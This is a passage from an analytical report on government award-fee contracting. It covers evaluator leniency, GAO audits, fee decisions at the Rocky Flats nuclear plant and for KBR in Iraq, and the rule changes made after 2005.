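Snyder, an Air Force major with 12 years in contracting, interviewed 11 contracting officers, four fee-determining officials and eight company representatives by telephone and promised them anonymity. Snyder asked whether evaluators started at zero and added fee for good work, or started at 100 percent and deducted fee for faults. A typical contracting officer replied, "Are you asking what we should do, or what we actually do?" Contracting officers generally said evaluators started at 100 percent.

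The fee-determining officials said they usually started from the board's recommendation, though one focused on what the contractor had done badly. Snyder's sample was small and included only fixed-price contracts with award fees, mostly for services or maintenance. An Air Force logistics agency had reached the same conclusion in 1993 from its own review. GAO's 2005 report also describes evaluators starting from the full fee, but it cites Snyder, so it isn't independent confirmation.

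The starting point matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose the board in the invented satellite-software contract has evidence for only 60 of the 100 points, and the firm clearly earned 45 of those and lost 15. A board that starts at zero and adds points gives the firm 45, while a board that starts at 100 and deducts points gives it 85. Development programs produce little testable evidence for years, so the starting point could easily decide much of the score.

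In its 2009 audit, GAO found that an Air Force program buying support services for staff overseas apparently treated nearly full payment as normal. A contracting official said a contractor had to do "a pretty bad job" to be rated merely "good", a rating that still earned it more than 85 percent of the fee. Across eight evaluation periods on two contracts, the median payment was 100 percent, even though the letters announcing the fees consistently said that the contractor had room to improve.

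Starting at 100 percent is easier to defend when the award fee is the contractor's only profit. GAO estimated that on 29 percent of defense award-fee and incentive-fee contracts, one reason officials used the fee was to reward merely satisfactory performance. The case for starting at 100 percent is weaker for the contracts Snyder studied, because their price was already supposed to include a normal profit.

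### Shared blame and hidden faults

Officials may also have excused contractors for problems the government caused. In an opinion piece for SpaceNews, Gill wrote that the government was to blame for cost growth as often as the contractor, because it provided money late or changed what it wanted. Contractors often earned higher fees by adapting to these problems.

Such an allowance is fair if it covers only the government's share of the problem. In the invented contract, the government delivered test equipment three weeks late, and the firm delivered the software two months late. Even if the late equipment caused three weeks of that delay, the firm was responsible for the rest. An official who can't separate the two causes may excuse the whole delay.

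Most of the company representatives Snyder interviewed said they did extra work under award-fee contracts to keep the board and the fee-determining official happy. Under an ordinary fixed-price contract, they would have claimed more money for some of this work. A high fee could therefore partly repay a contractor for work outside the award-fee plan, which would make it a poor guide to how well the contractor had done the work in the plan.

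Sometimes officials may not have known that anything was wrong. Gill wrote that the government had cut many program offices and left them few tools for measuring performance. The offices often relied on the contractor's own management data, which tended to be too optimistic. While a system was still only drawings, many program managers were unaware of major problems. An evaluator in this position could honestly give a score of 95 to work that deserved 65. Removing conflicts of interest from the board would not fix this, because its members would still lack the facts.

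### Keeping the contractor in business

An agency that gives a contractor a low score usually has to keep working with that contractor. The contracting officers in Snyder's study thought that fee-determining officials wanted contractors to remain financially "healthy" and took their profit into account. The officials denied this, saying they usually didn't know how much profit the original bid included.

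Companies planned on receiving most of the fee. They tracked how much each Air Force organization usually paid and reduced the profit in their bids accordingly. For example, on a fixed-price contract with a $400,000 award-fee pool, a firm that wanted $500,000 in profit and expected to earn 90 percent of the pool, or $360,000, would include only $140,000 of profit in its price.

| Share of award fee paid | Award fee | Total profit |
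|---|---|---|
| 90% | $360,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $340,000 |
| 0% | Nothing | $140,000 |

A firm needs most of the award fee to make its usual profit, though the government may think of the fee as a bonus for excellent work. Because past fees have been high, contractors bid low, which makes a low fee more damaging to them. The company representatives told Snyder that receiving little or no fee would put them at high risk, but that this almost never happened.

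### The trouble of giving a low score

A contractor has good reason to appeal a low score but not a high one. Snyder notes that agencies had excluded fee decisions from the normal disputes process until a federal appeals court ruled in February 1997 that they could not. Contractors may therefore be able to take an appeal further than before. Gill predicted a rash of lawsuits if officials refused to pay any award fee for satisfactory work.

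Companies worked hard to persuade boards that they deserved the fee, according to Snyder's interviews. An evaluator who wants to give a score of 60 has to answer their arguments with dates and examples, while a score of 93 needs much less support. The board for Titan IV recommended high ratings even though the comments behind them were too general to show whether the contractor had met the criteria.

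Careful evaluation may hardly seem worth the work on small contracts. At Maxwell Air Force Base, administering one contract with a $40,000 annual fee pool cost $152,000 a year. Cutting that contractor's score by 20 percentage points would have saved the government only $8,000. The Air Force Materiel Command, which supervises most of the service's major acquisitions, noted in its *Lessons Learned* that some contracts were too small to get the attention their award-fee plans required.

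Evaluators also don't pay the fee themselves. If unearned fee returns to the Treasury, a program office that scores strictly ends up in a dispute with its contractor and gains no money. It has more reason to be strict when it can spend unearned fee on other work in the program. Comparing scores under the two arrangements could show how much this matters, but GAO reported no such comparison.

It is plausible that the burden of justifying low scores kept evaluators from giving them, but this part of the explanation is largely unproven. The auditors documented poor records and high administrative costs without testing whether that burden affected scores.

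### Similar ratings in ordinary workplaces

Ratings are also often high when managers rate employees, even though these managers have no weapons program to defend. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, describe two common patterns, leniency (the average rating is higher than the average performance) and compression (ratings vary less than performance does). They cite research in which managers gave 60 to 70 percent of employees one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale.

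Award-fee scores look similar, with a median of 93 percent and few at 70 percent or less. But nobody has an independent measure of how well all the contractors performed, so this similarity alone doesn't prove that the scores were too high.

In *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) build on work by Prendergast and Topel (1996). They use a simple model of leniency in which a supervisor wants to rate a worker accurately but also cares about the worker's pay. The same mathematics can describe an evaluator who wants to avoid the trouble of giving a low score.

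Let *q* be the score the evaluator thinks the contractor deserves and *r* the score the evaluator gives. Each point below 100 costs the evaluator *k* in trouble. Inaccuracy also has a cost, which grows with the square of the error and with *c*, the importance the evaluator places on accuracy:

Total cost = *k*(100 − *r*) + (*c*/2)(*r* − *q*)²

Raising the score by a small amount saves trouble at a rate of *k* per point and adds inaccuracy at a rate of *c*(*r* − *q*). The total is lowest where the two are equal:

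*r* = *q* + *k*/*c*, up to a maximum of 100

Suppose the evaluator thinks the invented firm deserves 77, with *k* = 16 and *c* = 1. These values make the result match the Defense Department's median, so the example shows how leniency could work but is not evidence that it happened.

| Score given | Cost of trouble | Cost of inaccuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 368 | 0 | 368 |
| 85 | 240 | 32 | 272 |
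| 93 | 112 | 128 | 240 |
| 100 | 0 | 264.5 | 264.5 |

The evaluator gives a score of 93. If accuracy mattered twice as much (*c* = 2), the score would be 85.

The maximum score weakens the firm's incentive to improve. If the firm raised the quality of its work from 77 to 95, its score would rise only from 93 to 100. At $10,000 a point, it would gain $70,000 instead of the $180,000 accurate scoring would give it.

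Kusterer and Sliwka tested their model on 780 people recruited through an online labor platform. Some typed text from hard-to-read images, and others rated these workers after seeing a sample of their results. For the same results, raters gave higher scores when the worker's pay depended on the rating, even though the raters were anonymous and would not deal with the worker again. Paying raters for accuracy reduced this leniency. An award-fee board has much more at stake in its relationship with the contractor, so it is probably under more pressure to be lenient.

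Surprisingly, raters in the experiment who had been more generous to other people in a separate test were no more lenient. They spent longer on the ratings and were more accurate, which suggests that goodwill toward a contractor need not inflate the score.

### Uncertainty and favoritism

In Golman and Bhatia's model, managers are lenient because they are unsure how well someone has performed and would rather rate too high than too low. In their example, average performance is 50 and two employees appear to have performed at 60 and 40. The manager knows that 36 percent of the variation in observed performance is noise, so the best estimates are closer to the average, at 56.4 and 43.6. The manager also considers underrating someone six times worse than overrating them by the same amount, so adds 5.1 points to each estimate. The final ratings are about 61.5 and 48.7, which are both higher than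 the performance the manager observed, and the difference between the employees shrinks from 20 points to about 13.

Someone judging a satellite that exists only on paper is in a similar position. But researchers disagree about whether better information would lower the average score. Golman and Bhatia predict that it would, because a better-informed manager needs less of a safety margin. Kusterer and Sliwka found that raters with more information distinguished more sharply between good and bad work but were not noticeably less lenient. Bol (2011), in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, found more lenient and more tightly clustered ratings where information was harder to gather, and also where managers had strong relationships with their employees.

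Prendergast and Topel's original model was about favoritism, in which a supervisor cares more about some workers than others. Favoritism makes ratings harder to interpret than equal leniency toward everyone. If every board added 16 points, an outsider could subtract them, at least for scores below 100. But if one board adds 16 points for a contractor it likes and another adds only four, a contractor that deserves 77 scores 93 from the first board, which is higher than the 89 that a contractor deserving 85 gets from the second.

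Familiarity may have led evaluators to give higher ratings. A summary of research in the American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* reports that supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had worked with longer, even under a forced distribution, which limits how many people can receive each rating. Program officials and contractors often work together for years.

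### What has made ratings stricter

Some companies use calibration committees, in which managers compare and adjust the ratings proposed by several supervisors. Kusterer and Sliwka cite a study of a large multinational company in which these committees tended to reduce leniency. Grabner, Kunneke and Moers studied another company in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*. Supervisors there who inflated ratings received lower ratings themselves, and those who distinguished more between their employees were more likely to be promoted.

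Committee members can have their own motives for changing a rating. In *Calibration in the Performance Evaluation Process*, Bol, Braga De Aguiar and Lill used data on 737 employees and 114 supervisors to examine conflicts between committee members' incentives and those of direct supervisors.

An award-fee board normally rates one contractor and has no other boards' ratings to compare with its own. A panel that reviewed scores from many programs and held unusually generous boards to account would be closer to a calibration committee, but it would first have to deal with agencies' different rating scales.

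Adding more members to a board may also do little if they all rely on the same information. In a laboratory experiment that Kusterer and Sliwka describe, ratings were less compressed when several raters had independent information or when a single rater had several pieces of information. Six board members who hear the same briefing from the program manager have little more information than one member would.

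Better information may help only if other people can see the ratings. *How Control System Design Affects Performance Evaluation Compression* (2016) reports an experiment in which more accurate information led managers to distinguish more between stronger and weaker employees, but only when the results were transparent. An agency could publish each contractor's score and the reasons for it, though this might also make a low score harder to give.

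Rewarding evaluators for accuracy is harder in government than in an experiment. Kusterer and Sliwka knew exactly how many images each worker had typed correctly. Officials scoring a satellite contract may not learn whether their ratings were right until years later, when many have moved to other jobs.

### Whether contractors earned their ratings

High ratings could also mean the fee was motivating firms to improve. Suppose monitors in the hypothetical contract find serious testing problems after three months, when the firm's work deserves a 65. They warn the firm, which assigns better engineers and fixes the problems before the period ends. A final score of 92 could then be accurate, and the firm would have improved to avoid losing part of its fee.

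Gill argued that award fees gave contractors' leaders quick feedback, and that many of the contractors' program managers took notice because their annual bonuses depended on the rating. GAO found that some programs assessed contractors partway through a period. All the government officials Snyder interviewed thought award fees improved performance, and no contracting officer said that any of their award-fee contracts had failed.

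The company representatives were less convinced, and told Snyder that the fee made little difference unless the company shared it with employees. Their doubts are fairly credible because their companies benefited from these contracts, which gave them more reason to exaggerate the fee's influence than to play it down.

This explanation is most plausible for services, where a contractor can fix a fault within weeks. It fits two of the cases poorly. The Titan IV board's ratings rose while parts of the program were years late, and the Customs and Border Protection contractor received a passing score and then failed to fix its problems. Some high or passing scores therefore did not reflect successful correction, but auditors tend to report bad examples, so these cases don't show how common this was.

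Several kinds of evidence could help separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If contractors corrected their faults | If evaluators were lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors' notes during the period | Faults appear early and are fixed by the end | Faults remain, or the notes are too vague to tell |
| Scores from outsiders who examine the same work | About as high as the board's | Lower |
| Scores after a switch from judgment to measurement | Little change | A sudden drop |
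| Scores for the same contractor after new evaluators take over | Little change | Often a noticeable change |

The drop in the Joint Strike Fighter contractor's scores after officials introduced formulas points toward leniency but doesn't prove it.

*Supervisors and performance systems* describes a study in which some supervisors gave high ratings regardless of how good their incoming team was, while others gave low ones. The supervisors who gave high ratings may have been lenient, or they may have been better managers whose teams improved. Likewise, when a new program office takes over evaluating a contractor, it could change the contractor's performance as well as the score. Researchers would need a separate measure, such as software defects or missed deliveries, to tell whether performance had changed or only the scoring.

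The most direct test would be to have outsiders score the same performance. An agency could give the records from a random sample of evaluation periods to qualified people who had no stake in the program and did not know the original scores. These reviewers would need the monitors' notes and test results as well as the program office's summary, because with only the summary they might repeat its mistakes. GAO's payment data cover hundreds of evaluation periods but include no second set of scores.

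## Safety performance scored by a panel

In 1989, Department of Energy officials scored the same six months of work at the Rocky Flats plant twice, once before federal agents searched the plant and once after. The plant, near Denver, Colorado, made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Part of the award fee depended on how well its operator, Rockwell International, protected workers and the environment. The second scoring cut the fee by 30 percent.

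Safety is especially hard for a board to score because a careless operator can go years without a serious accident. Evaluators learn little about the risk from a period without accidents, so they depend heavily on inspections and the operator's own records.

### High scores at Rocky Flats

Rockwell ran the plant from 1975 to 1989, under an award-fee contract from 1979 on. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) examined how far environmental, safety and health problems had affected the fee. GAO found that Rockwell had received $26.8 million in award fees for fiscal years 1986 to 1988, about 84 percent of the amount available, while significant problems persisted in all three areas.

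GAO's *Information on Award Fees Paid at Selected DOE Facilities* (1989) gives the department's half-yearly scores for the last two of those years.

| Period | Overall | Safety and health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1986 to March 1987 | 91.3 | 87 | 94 |
| April to September 1987 | 92.1 | 87 | 87 |
| October 1987 to March 1988 | 90.8 | 80 | 94 |
| April to September 1988 | 91.3 | 81 | Scored with safety and health |

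The department scored environmental performance separately in three periods and gave it 94, or "excellent", in two of them. The safety and health score dropped from 87 to about 80, but the overall score hardly changed, because environment, safety and health together counted for only 20 to 30 percent of it.

GAO (1989) described the last of these periods in a separate report on how contractors handled hazardous waste. The report doesn't name the plant, but the state and the fees match Rocky Flats. In May 1988, Colorado charged the department and its contractor with seven violations of hazardous-waste law, including inaccurate operating records and improperly marked waste containers. The evaluators noted problems in this area but said Rockwell's efforts appeared "responsive to the needs of the plant". They rated environment, safety and health "good", and Rockwell received $4.8 million of the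 $6.3 million available.

A much lower safety score would have cost Rockwell fairly little. Environment, safety and health counted for 20 percent of the overall score in that period. The board scored that area at 81, so the other areas must have averaged about 94 to produce an overall score of 91.3. If the board had scored it at 60 instead, the overall score would have dropped by 4.2 points (0.2 × 21). At another Energy Department plant, a 4.2-point difference was worth 10 percent of the fee. On a similar scale, Rockwell would have lost about $630,000.

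Officials also had warnings from outside the department. GAO's *Summary of Major Problems at DOE's Rocky Flats Plant* came out in October 1988, the month after this period ended.

### The same work, scored again

Bruce Twining, who managed the Energy Department's Albuquerque office, was the fee-determining official for Rocky Flats. In May 1989, he concluded that Rockwell should receive $5,176,482 for operating the plant from October 1988 to March 1989. On June 6, about 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the plant for evidence of environmental crimes, according to *The Boeing Company v. The United States* (Lettow, 2007), a federal court opinion on the dispute over Rockwell's fees.

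The department then sent an acting manager, Edward Goldberg, and a team of specialists to the plant. Goldberg proposed a lower fee based on what they found, and Twining adopted it. Officials at headquarters thought this was still too high and ordered a further cut. They also overrode a different local manager on the fee for the next half-year.

| Period | Local decision before the search | Local decision after the search | Paid on orders from headquarters |
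|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 to March 1989 | $5,176,482 | $3,628,622 | $2,716,624 |
| April to September 1989 | None yet | $3,114,245 | $1,241,604 |

The first of these periods had ended two months before the search, so the cuts can't reflect any change in Rockwell's work. Twining later testified that, judging by the new information, his board had "graded Rockwell too high" on environment, safety and health. He also said that many more people examined the plant in detail after the search than before it. Both remarks suggest that the original board lacked facts, whatever its motives.

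The lower scores weren't necessarily right, however. Twining testified that he was comfortable with all three grades, including the original one. After a criminal search, officials had a strong reason to look strict. The government also believed that Twining was a potential subject of the investigation.

In March 1992, Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to felony and misdemeanor violations of two environmental laws. It paid an $18.5 million fine, about 70 percent of the award fees it had received for fiscal 1986 to 1988. The suspicions that had prompted the search never led to charges, and the plea concerned different violations. The plea shows that Rockwell broke environmental law at a plant with excellent environmental scores, but it doesn't by itself show which half-years the board misjudged. In a separate civil suit, a jury found Rockwell liable for false claims against the government in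 three of ten periods and cleared it for the other seven.

Rockwell also sued over the fees for fiscal 1989, and in 2007 the court held that the department had breached the contract. Under the contract, the manager of the Albuquerque office was to determine the fee "subjectively". Judge Lettow wrote that headquarters could have replaced the manager, amended the contract or asked the manager to seek its agreement, but could not dictate the amount. According to *Award Fee Determination Must Be Made By Designated Official* (2007), a note on the case by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court restored the local managers' decisions. For plant operations, the fees they had set were about $2.8 million more than Rockwell had received.

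One named official thus exercised the department's discretion over the fee, and the contractor could hold the department to that official's judgment. An agency that wants a stricter body to make the final decision must write that into the contract before work begins.

### Why the scores had been so high

According to GAO, Rockwell received its fees because evaluators had played down significant deficiencies, the process had favored production over safety, and the headquarters offices responsible for the plant's work had not reviewed the evaluations.

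In the last period of fiscal 1988, production, cost and quality together counted for 45 percent of the score, more than twice the weight given to environment, safety and health.

Even a large weight for safety does not reduce the fee if evaluators score deficiencies too leniently. GAO found several cases in which officials judged that a contractor's accomplishments outweighed its violations. An Army contractor had caused preventable spills of hazardous materials, and the EPA had proposed an $86,500 penalty for other violations. The Army assessed environmental performance as part of management, where it also credited the contractor with a smooth move to a compressed work schedule. The contractor scored 86 for management and received 91 percent of its award fee.

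GAO said it could not judge whether the accomplishments in these cases should have outweighed the violations. Some accomplishments, such as cleaning up spills promptly, reduce harm. A well-run work schedule doesn't make a spill less dangerous, but an evaluator who adds up good and bad points can let good scheduling offset a spill.

The award fee mattered more at Energy because the department shielded its contractors from most other financial penalties. It reimbursed their fines and legal costs unless top managers had acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct. In two cases between 1987 and 1989, it paid $295,000 in settlements over waste violations and $528,639 in legal costs. The Defense Department, with a few exceptions, made its contractors pay such costs themselves.

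### Five other nuclear sites

GAO's fact sheet also covers five other Energy sites in fiscal 1987 and 1988. West Valley used a 50-point scale, so its scores are doubled here. A weight of zero means environment, safety and health had no separate category in at least one period.

| Site | Range of overall scores | Share of fee paid, 1987 | Share of fee paid, 1988 | Weight on environment, safety and health, 1987 | Weight, 1988 |
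|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | 91–92 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 25–30% | 20–30% |
| Feed Materials Production Center (Fernald), Ohio | 75–86 | 46.5% | 63.7% | 50% | 35% |
| Pantex, Texas | 92–94 | 80.0% | 89.0% | 0–10% | 10% |
| West Valley, New York | 68–80 | 70.7% | 77.0% | 10–15% | 15–20% |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, New Mexico | 88–91 | 70.9% | 84.6% | 0–15% | 10–15% |
| Y-12, Tennessee | 91–92 | 79.1% | 77.5% | 25% | 25% |

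Fernald's detailed scores only weakly support the idea that a heavy safety weight makes a board stricter, although Fernald had the heaviest weight and received the smallest share of its fee in both years. In early fiscal 1987, its environmental work was rated "marginal" at 70, which must have lowered its overall score, but it scored 86 for safety and health in the same half-year. By 1988, it scored 86 to 88 in both areas, slightly above its overall scores of about 85 and 86, so environment, safety and health were raising its fee.

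Fernald's environmental score rose from 78 to 87 during a half-year in which regulators cited the site for hazardous-waste violations. Between November 10 and December 23, 1987, the EPA and the state of Ohio issued three notices covering 17 violations, including inadequate waste analysis and emergency planning. The evaluators counted the violations and four other weaknesses against the contractor, but credited it with 20 accomplishments and rated its environmental management "excellent". Regulators issued further notices in the next half-year, for which the evaluators listed 27 accomplishments and gave the same rating.

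Another contractor in Ohio, which GAO doesn't name, lost its entire award fee twice because of poor environmental management. In 1984, an Energy Department task force found that the contractor's managers saw no problem with running facilities that clearly broke the rules. It also concluded that high award-fee ratings had given the contractor a false impression of its performance. The contractor still received 76 percent of the fee for April to September 1984.

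About two months into the next period, Ohio's attorney general announced plans to sue the contractor and the department over 22 alleged violations. The department then withheld the entire $1.18 million award fee for that period. It paid no award fee for the following period either, and another company replaced the contractor in fiscal 1986.

Environment and safety together had a weight of only 20 percent in the first of those two periods, so under a simple weighted average, even a score of zero would have lowered the total by no more than 20 points. But the department's guidelines allowed officials to withhold the whole fee if work in any one area was less than minimally acceptable. Such a minimum prevents good production from making up for bad safety as long as officials are willing to declare that the contractor has fallen below it, which in this case they did only after the state threatened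 to sue.

### The repair and its first test

On June 27, 1989, three weeks after the search of Rocky Flats, the Secretary of Energy announced that at least 51 percent of the available award fee would depend on compliance with environmental, safety and health requirements. A contractor that failed in any of these areas could lose the entire fee. The department also began to require that headquarters agree to each fee decision.

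GAO had also asked for more specific rules, so that contractors would know in advance what certain kinds of safety problems would cost them and officials would have to account for every deficiency before deciding the fee. The department added milestones and performance objectives to its award-fee plans but maintained that the process needed some discretion.

GAO's *Increased Rating Results in Award Fee to Rocky Flats Contractor* (1992) examined the first fee decision for Rockwell's replacement, EG&G, which had taken over the plant in January 1990. The department paid EG&G a fixed fee until April 1991, when it switched to an award fee. The first evaluation covered April to June.

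The award-fee board consisted of senior officials from the department's Rocky Flats office and one representative of Defense Programs, the headquarters office in charge of weapons production. It scored ten areas and gave most of the weight to the five related to environment, safety and health. The total came to 76, or "satisfactory", which earned EG&G its base fee but no award fee.

The board, made up almost entirely of local officials, reported 29 significant deficiencies and dozens of lesser ones, such as incomplete emergency response plans. Its evaluation was stricter than any Rockwell had received in the two years covered by the fact sheet.

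The fee-determining official, who managed the Rocky Flats office, raised the score to 86, or "good", and awarded EG&G $1,733,300. Under the award-fee plan, work could be rated "good" only if it had no significant deficiencies. The official's written explanation did not address the 29 the board had listed, and parts of it contradicted the board's findings.

| Subject | Award-fee board | Fee-determining official |
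|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | EG&G had not done enough to build awareness of safety | EG&G's efforts to create a safety culture were evident |
| Management | Took little initiative to find problems, and fixed them only when told to | Had a very positive attitude toward correcting problems |

The official told GAO that he accepted the board's findings and differed only in what he expected of EG&G. The board had measured the company against the absolute standards in the plan, while he gave it credit for progress. He did not think any contractor could have met those standards yet, given the condition of the plant EG&G inherited.

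This argument has some merit, because a fee that EG&G couldn't earn would not motivate it, and penalizing the company for Rockwell's neglect would be unfair. But the department could have written goals for progress into the plan, such as correcting a certain number of inherited faults by June. EG&G would then have known what it had to do, and the board could have checked whether it had done so. The official also credited EG&G with production achievements and better publicity, which have little to do with safety or the condition of the plant in 1990.

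The way he raised the score also made the 51 percent rule impossible to check. He left the scores for the ten areas alone and added ten points to the total. Suppose the safety areas had a combined weight of exactly 51 percent. Either of these changes would have produced the same increase:

| Change in the area scores | Increase in the total |
|---|---|
| 19.6 more points in every safety area, none elsewhere | 0.51 × 19.6 = 10 |
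| 20.4 more points in every other area, none for safety | 0.49 × 20.4 = 10 |

In the first case, the official would be disagreeing with the board about safety. In the second, he would be paying for production and other work while leaving the safety scores unchanged. He told GAO that the rule was satisfied because everything EG&G did at the plant related directly or indirectly to environment, safety and health, an interpretation that would permit almost any fee.

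Headquarters reviewed this decision, though it had not reviewed those made during Rockwell's best-paid years. The department had added the review to correct its preference for production, but it required the approval of Defense Programs, the office in charge of production. Defense Programs fully supported the higher score, as did the office responsible for environmental cleanup. The Office of Environment, Safety and Health, which had only an advisory role, objected that the official's explanation did not justify the fee, since the board had rated every area marginal or satisfactory.

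GAO studied only this three-month period and made no new recommendations. Department officials defended the fee and emphasized EG&G's progress. The case shows that the new rules could not prevent a generous decision, but it does not show how often officials overruled their boards.

The department could also be much harsher. At the end of 2014, it gave the company running Los Alamos National Laboratory $6.25 million of a possible $63 million, citing a first-degree performance failure, its most serious category. This account comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had campaigned for a lower fee.

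### Award fees and electrocutions in Iraq

In January 2008, Staff Sergeant Ryan Maseth was electrocuted while showering in a barracks in Iraq that the contractor KBR maintained for the US Army. Three months later, the Army decided to pay KBR another $34.4 million in award fees.

KBR earned its fees under LOGCAP III, a contract for supporting troops abroad. It received a base fee of 1 percent of estimated costs and could earn an award fee of up to another 2 percent, according to *Rewarding Failure*, Smith's testimony to a committee of Senate Democrats. Smith, who had managed the contract for the Army until August 2004, thought it "highly inappropriate" to pay KBR the award fees while its electrical work was dangerously substandard.

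*LOGCAP Award Fees* (Ingold, 2009) includes the Army's list of KBR's award fees for running base camps in Iraq, which makes the timing clearer.

| Period of work | Date of decision | Award fee |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 to June 2007 | October 17, 2007 | $48,934,408 |
| July to December 2007 | April 7, 2008 | $34,417,848 |

By Smith's account, the April 2008 payment was about 86 percent of a possible $40 million. It covered work in the second half of 2007, and Maseth died in January 2008, so the board had no obligation to count his death in that score.

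But a death can also be evidence about earlier work. If the wiring had been dangerous since the autumn, KBR's maintenance then was worse than anyone had realized. Twining had lowered Rockwell's fee for a completed period because of later findings, and the Army could have looked for similar evidence before it decided KBR's fee. It had another reason to look, since Maseth's death prompted a review of 17 other electrocution deaths in Iraq (Raw Story, 2010).

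KBR eventually lost fees for the period in which Maseth died. Government Executive's *Army awards KBR more work in Iraq* (2010) reported that the Army had found KBR's performance in the first four months of 2008 too poor to earn $20 million in potential fees. Raw Story reported that KBR told shareholders it had lost about $25 million because of flawed electrical work. The two sums may cover different periods or contracts. If the fee pool stayed at the previous half-year's rate of $40 million for six months, it would have been about $27 million for the four months, and KBR would have lost most of it by either figure.

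The Army announced this decision in early 2010, almost two years after the period ended. KBR denied wrongdoing, and Army investigators found insufficient evidence to hold anyone criminally responsible for the death. In the same month, the Army gave the company more work in Iraq.

Smith argued that the trouble had started years earlier. The first boards on the contract met in 2005 and gave KBR 82 percent of the available fee, even though the Army had not yet approved KBR's purchasing, accounting and estimating systems. Sound business systems and cost control made up most of the award-fee criteria. The director of the Defense Contract Audit Agency later testified that the agency's evaluators had told the boards these deficiencies did not justify any award fee. Other board members resisted, and the boards became quite contentious. Like the safety office at Energy, the auditors knew most about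 the problem but could not stop the payment.

Smith thought the boards were "staged or managed" to reach a decision that the Army had already made. In Smith's view, the Army considered KBR too important to hold to account. The Army said it was concerned that KBR or its subcontractors might stop working. Smith found this implausible because KBR would then have lost all its military business.

Smith said the Army had removed him for resisting its approach to KBR, and he was no longer in charge when the boards met, so his impression of them is weaker evidence than the auditors' evaluations. A government inspection gives his broader complaint some support. In September 2008, the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors' work, cited a systemic failure in KBR's quality system. The agency's director said the failure had led to life-threatening conditions for personnel.

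### Taking back fee after an injury or death

In October 2009, Congress passed a law on award fees for contractors that endanger government personnel. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Award-Fee Reductions for Health and Safety Issues* (2010) put it into effect on November 12, 2010, more than six months after the law's deadline.

If a contractor or its subcontractor causes the death or permanent disability of a civilian or military government employee through gross negligence or reckless disregard for safety, the contracting officer must consider reducing or denying the award fee for that period. The government may also recover any fee it has already paid for it.

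The duty is only to consider a cut, and it depends on an outcome in a legal proceeding:

| Proceeding | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Criminal | A conviction |
| Civil | A finding of fault or liability that costs the contractor at least $5,000 |
| Administrative | A finding of fault and liability, with a fine of at least $5,000 or other payments above $100,000 |
| Settlement of any of these | The contractor acknowledges fault, in a case that could have led to one of the outcomes above |

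A later version of the rule, DFARS's *Award fee reduction or denial for jeopardizing the health or safety*, also covers companies outside the jurisdiction of US courts. For these companies, a final finding of fault by a Defense Department investigation is sufficient grounds for reducing or denying the fee. This matters for a contract like KBR's, where subcontractors abroad may do much of the work.

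The law adds little to officials' existing discretion over fees for the current period. The Army denied KBR its fee for early 2008 based on the company's performance, without a finding of fault in a criminal case. The power to recover fees already paid is more useful, because a court may not decide who was at fault until years after the board has scored the period.

Even so, the rule probably wouldn't have put KBR's $34.4 million at risk. It applies to the fee for the period in which the death or injury occurred, which in Maseth's case was early 2008. Even if a court had found that KBR recklessly neglected the wiring throughout 2007, the company could have kept the award fee it earned for maintaining the barracks that year.

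## The rules written after 2005 and what they changed

GAO published its defense audit in December 2005. Over the next six years, the Defense Department, Congress and the White House responded with rules. The early ones advised defense programs to be stricter, and the later ones were binding on agencies across the government.

| Date | Rule | Who had to follow it | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
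| March 2006 | Defense memorandum | Defense Department | Rollover only in exceptional circumstances, and fees linked to events such as design reviews and system demonstrations |
| October 2006 | Section 814 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2007 | Defense Department | A legal duty to write guidance, collect data on fees and measure whether they work |
| April 2007 | Defense memorandum | Defense Department, for new contracts | No award fee for unsatisfactory work, and at most half for satisfactory work |
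| December 2007 | Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | All agencies | A request to review fee policies along the same lines |
| October 2008 | Section 867 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2009 | The councils that write the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) | One year to write similar rules for civilian agencies |
| October 2009 | Interim change to the FAR | All agencies, for new contracts | A ban on rollover and a standard rating scale |
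| 2011 | Change to the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR | Defense Department | 40 percent of the pool held for the final evaluation, and no payments before an evaluation |

### From advice to regulation

The Defense Department's first memorandum discouraged rollover but did not forbid it. Seven months later, Congress required the reforms by law. Section 814 required guidance that tied fees to cost, schedule and technical results, but it set no percentages and let the department decide when, if ever, rollover was appropriate.

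The department supplied the percentages in April 2007. It also told contracting officers to combine an incentive fee with an award fee when they could measure some results objectively but wanted to judge others subjectively. This guidance took effect on August 1, 2007, and did not apply to older contracts, so a program that had signed a long contract in 2005 could keep paying under its old award-fee plan for years.

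OMB, the White House's budget office, extended the same ideas to civilian agencies that December. It asked contracting officers to write down the risks, costs and benefits before choosing an award fee, and to get a superior's approval. But OMB sent its memorandum to senior procurement officials, and the guidance could change little until they rewrote their agencies' policies and told the people who ran the contracts.

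Congress then gave the FAR councils until October 14, 2009 to put the reforms into regulation. They issued an interim rule that day, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2008-008, Award Fee Language Revision* (2009), without the usual public comment beforehand. The final version, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Award-Fee Language Revision* (2010), took effect on October 29, 2010. Contracting officers can depart from the FAR only through a formal deviation, so a FAR rule has much more force than a memorandum.

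The councils went further than Congress had asked by banning rollover outright. Section 867 had called for direction on the circumstances, "if any", in which agencies could use it. The councils argued that a second chance to earn a fee made the rating for each period less effective, and that agencies rarely used rollover.

They also suggested that rollover may have made evaluators "more conservative in their ratings", because evaluators knew that the contractor could recover the money. The councils mentioned this to show that the ban would cost small businesses little. But if the suggestion is right, evaluators might become more generous once rollover is gone. In the earlier example, the invented firm scored 60 and ended up with about 91 percent of the fee through rollover. If an evaluator gave the firm a score of 91 instead, the government would pay about the same fee without breaking the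 ban.

### What GAO measured in 2009

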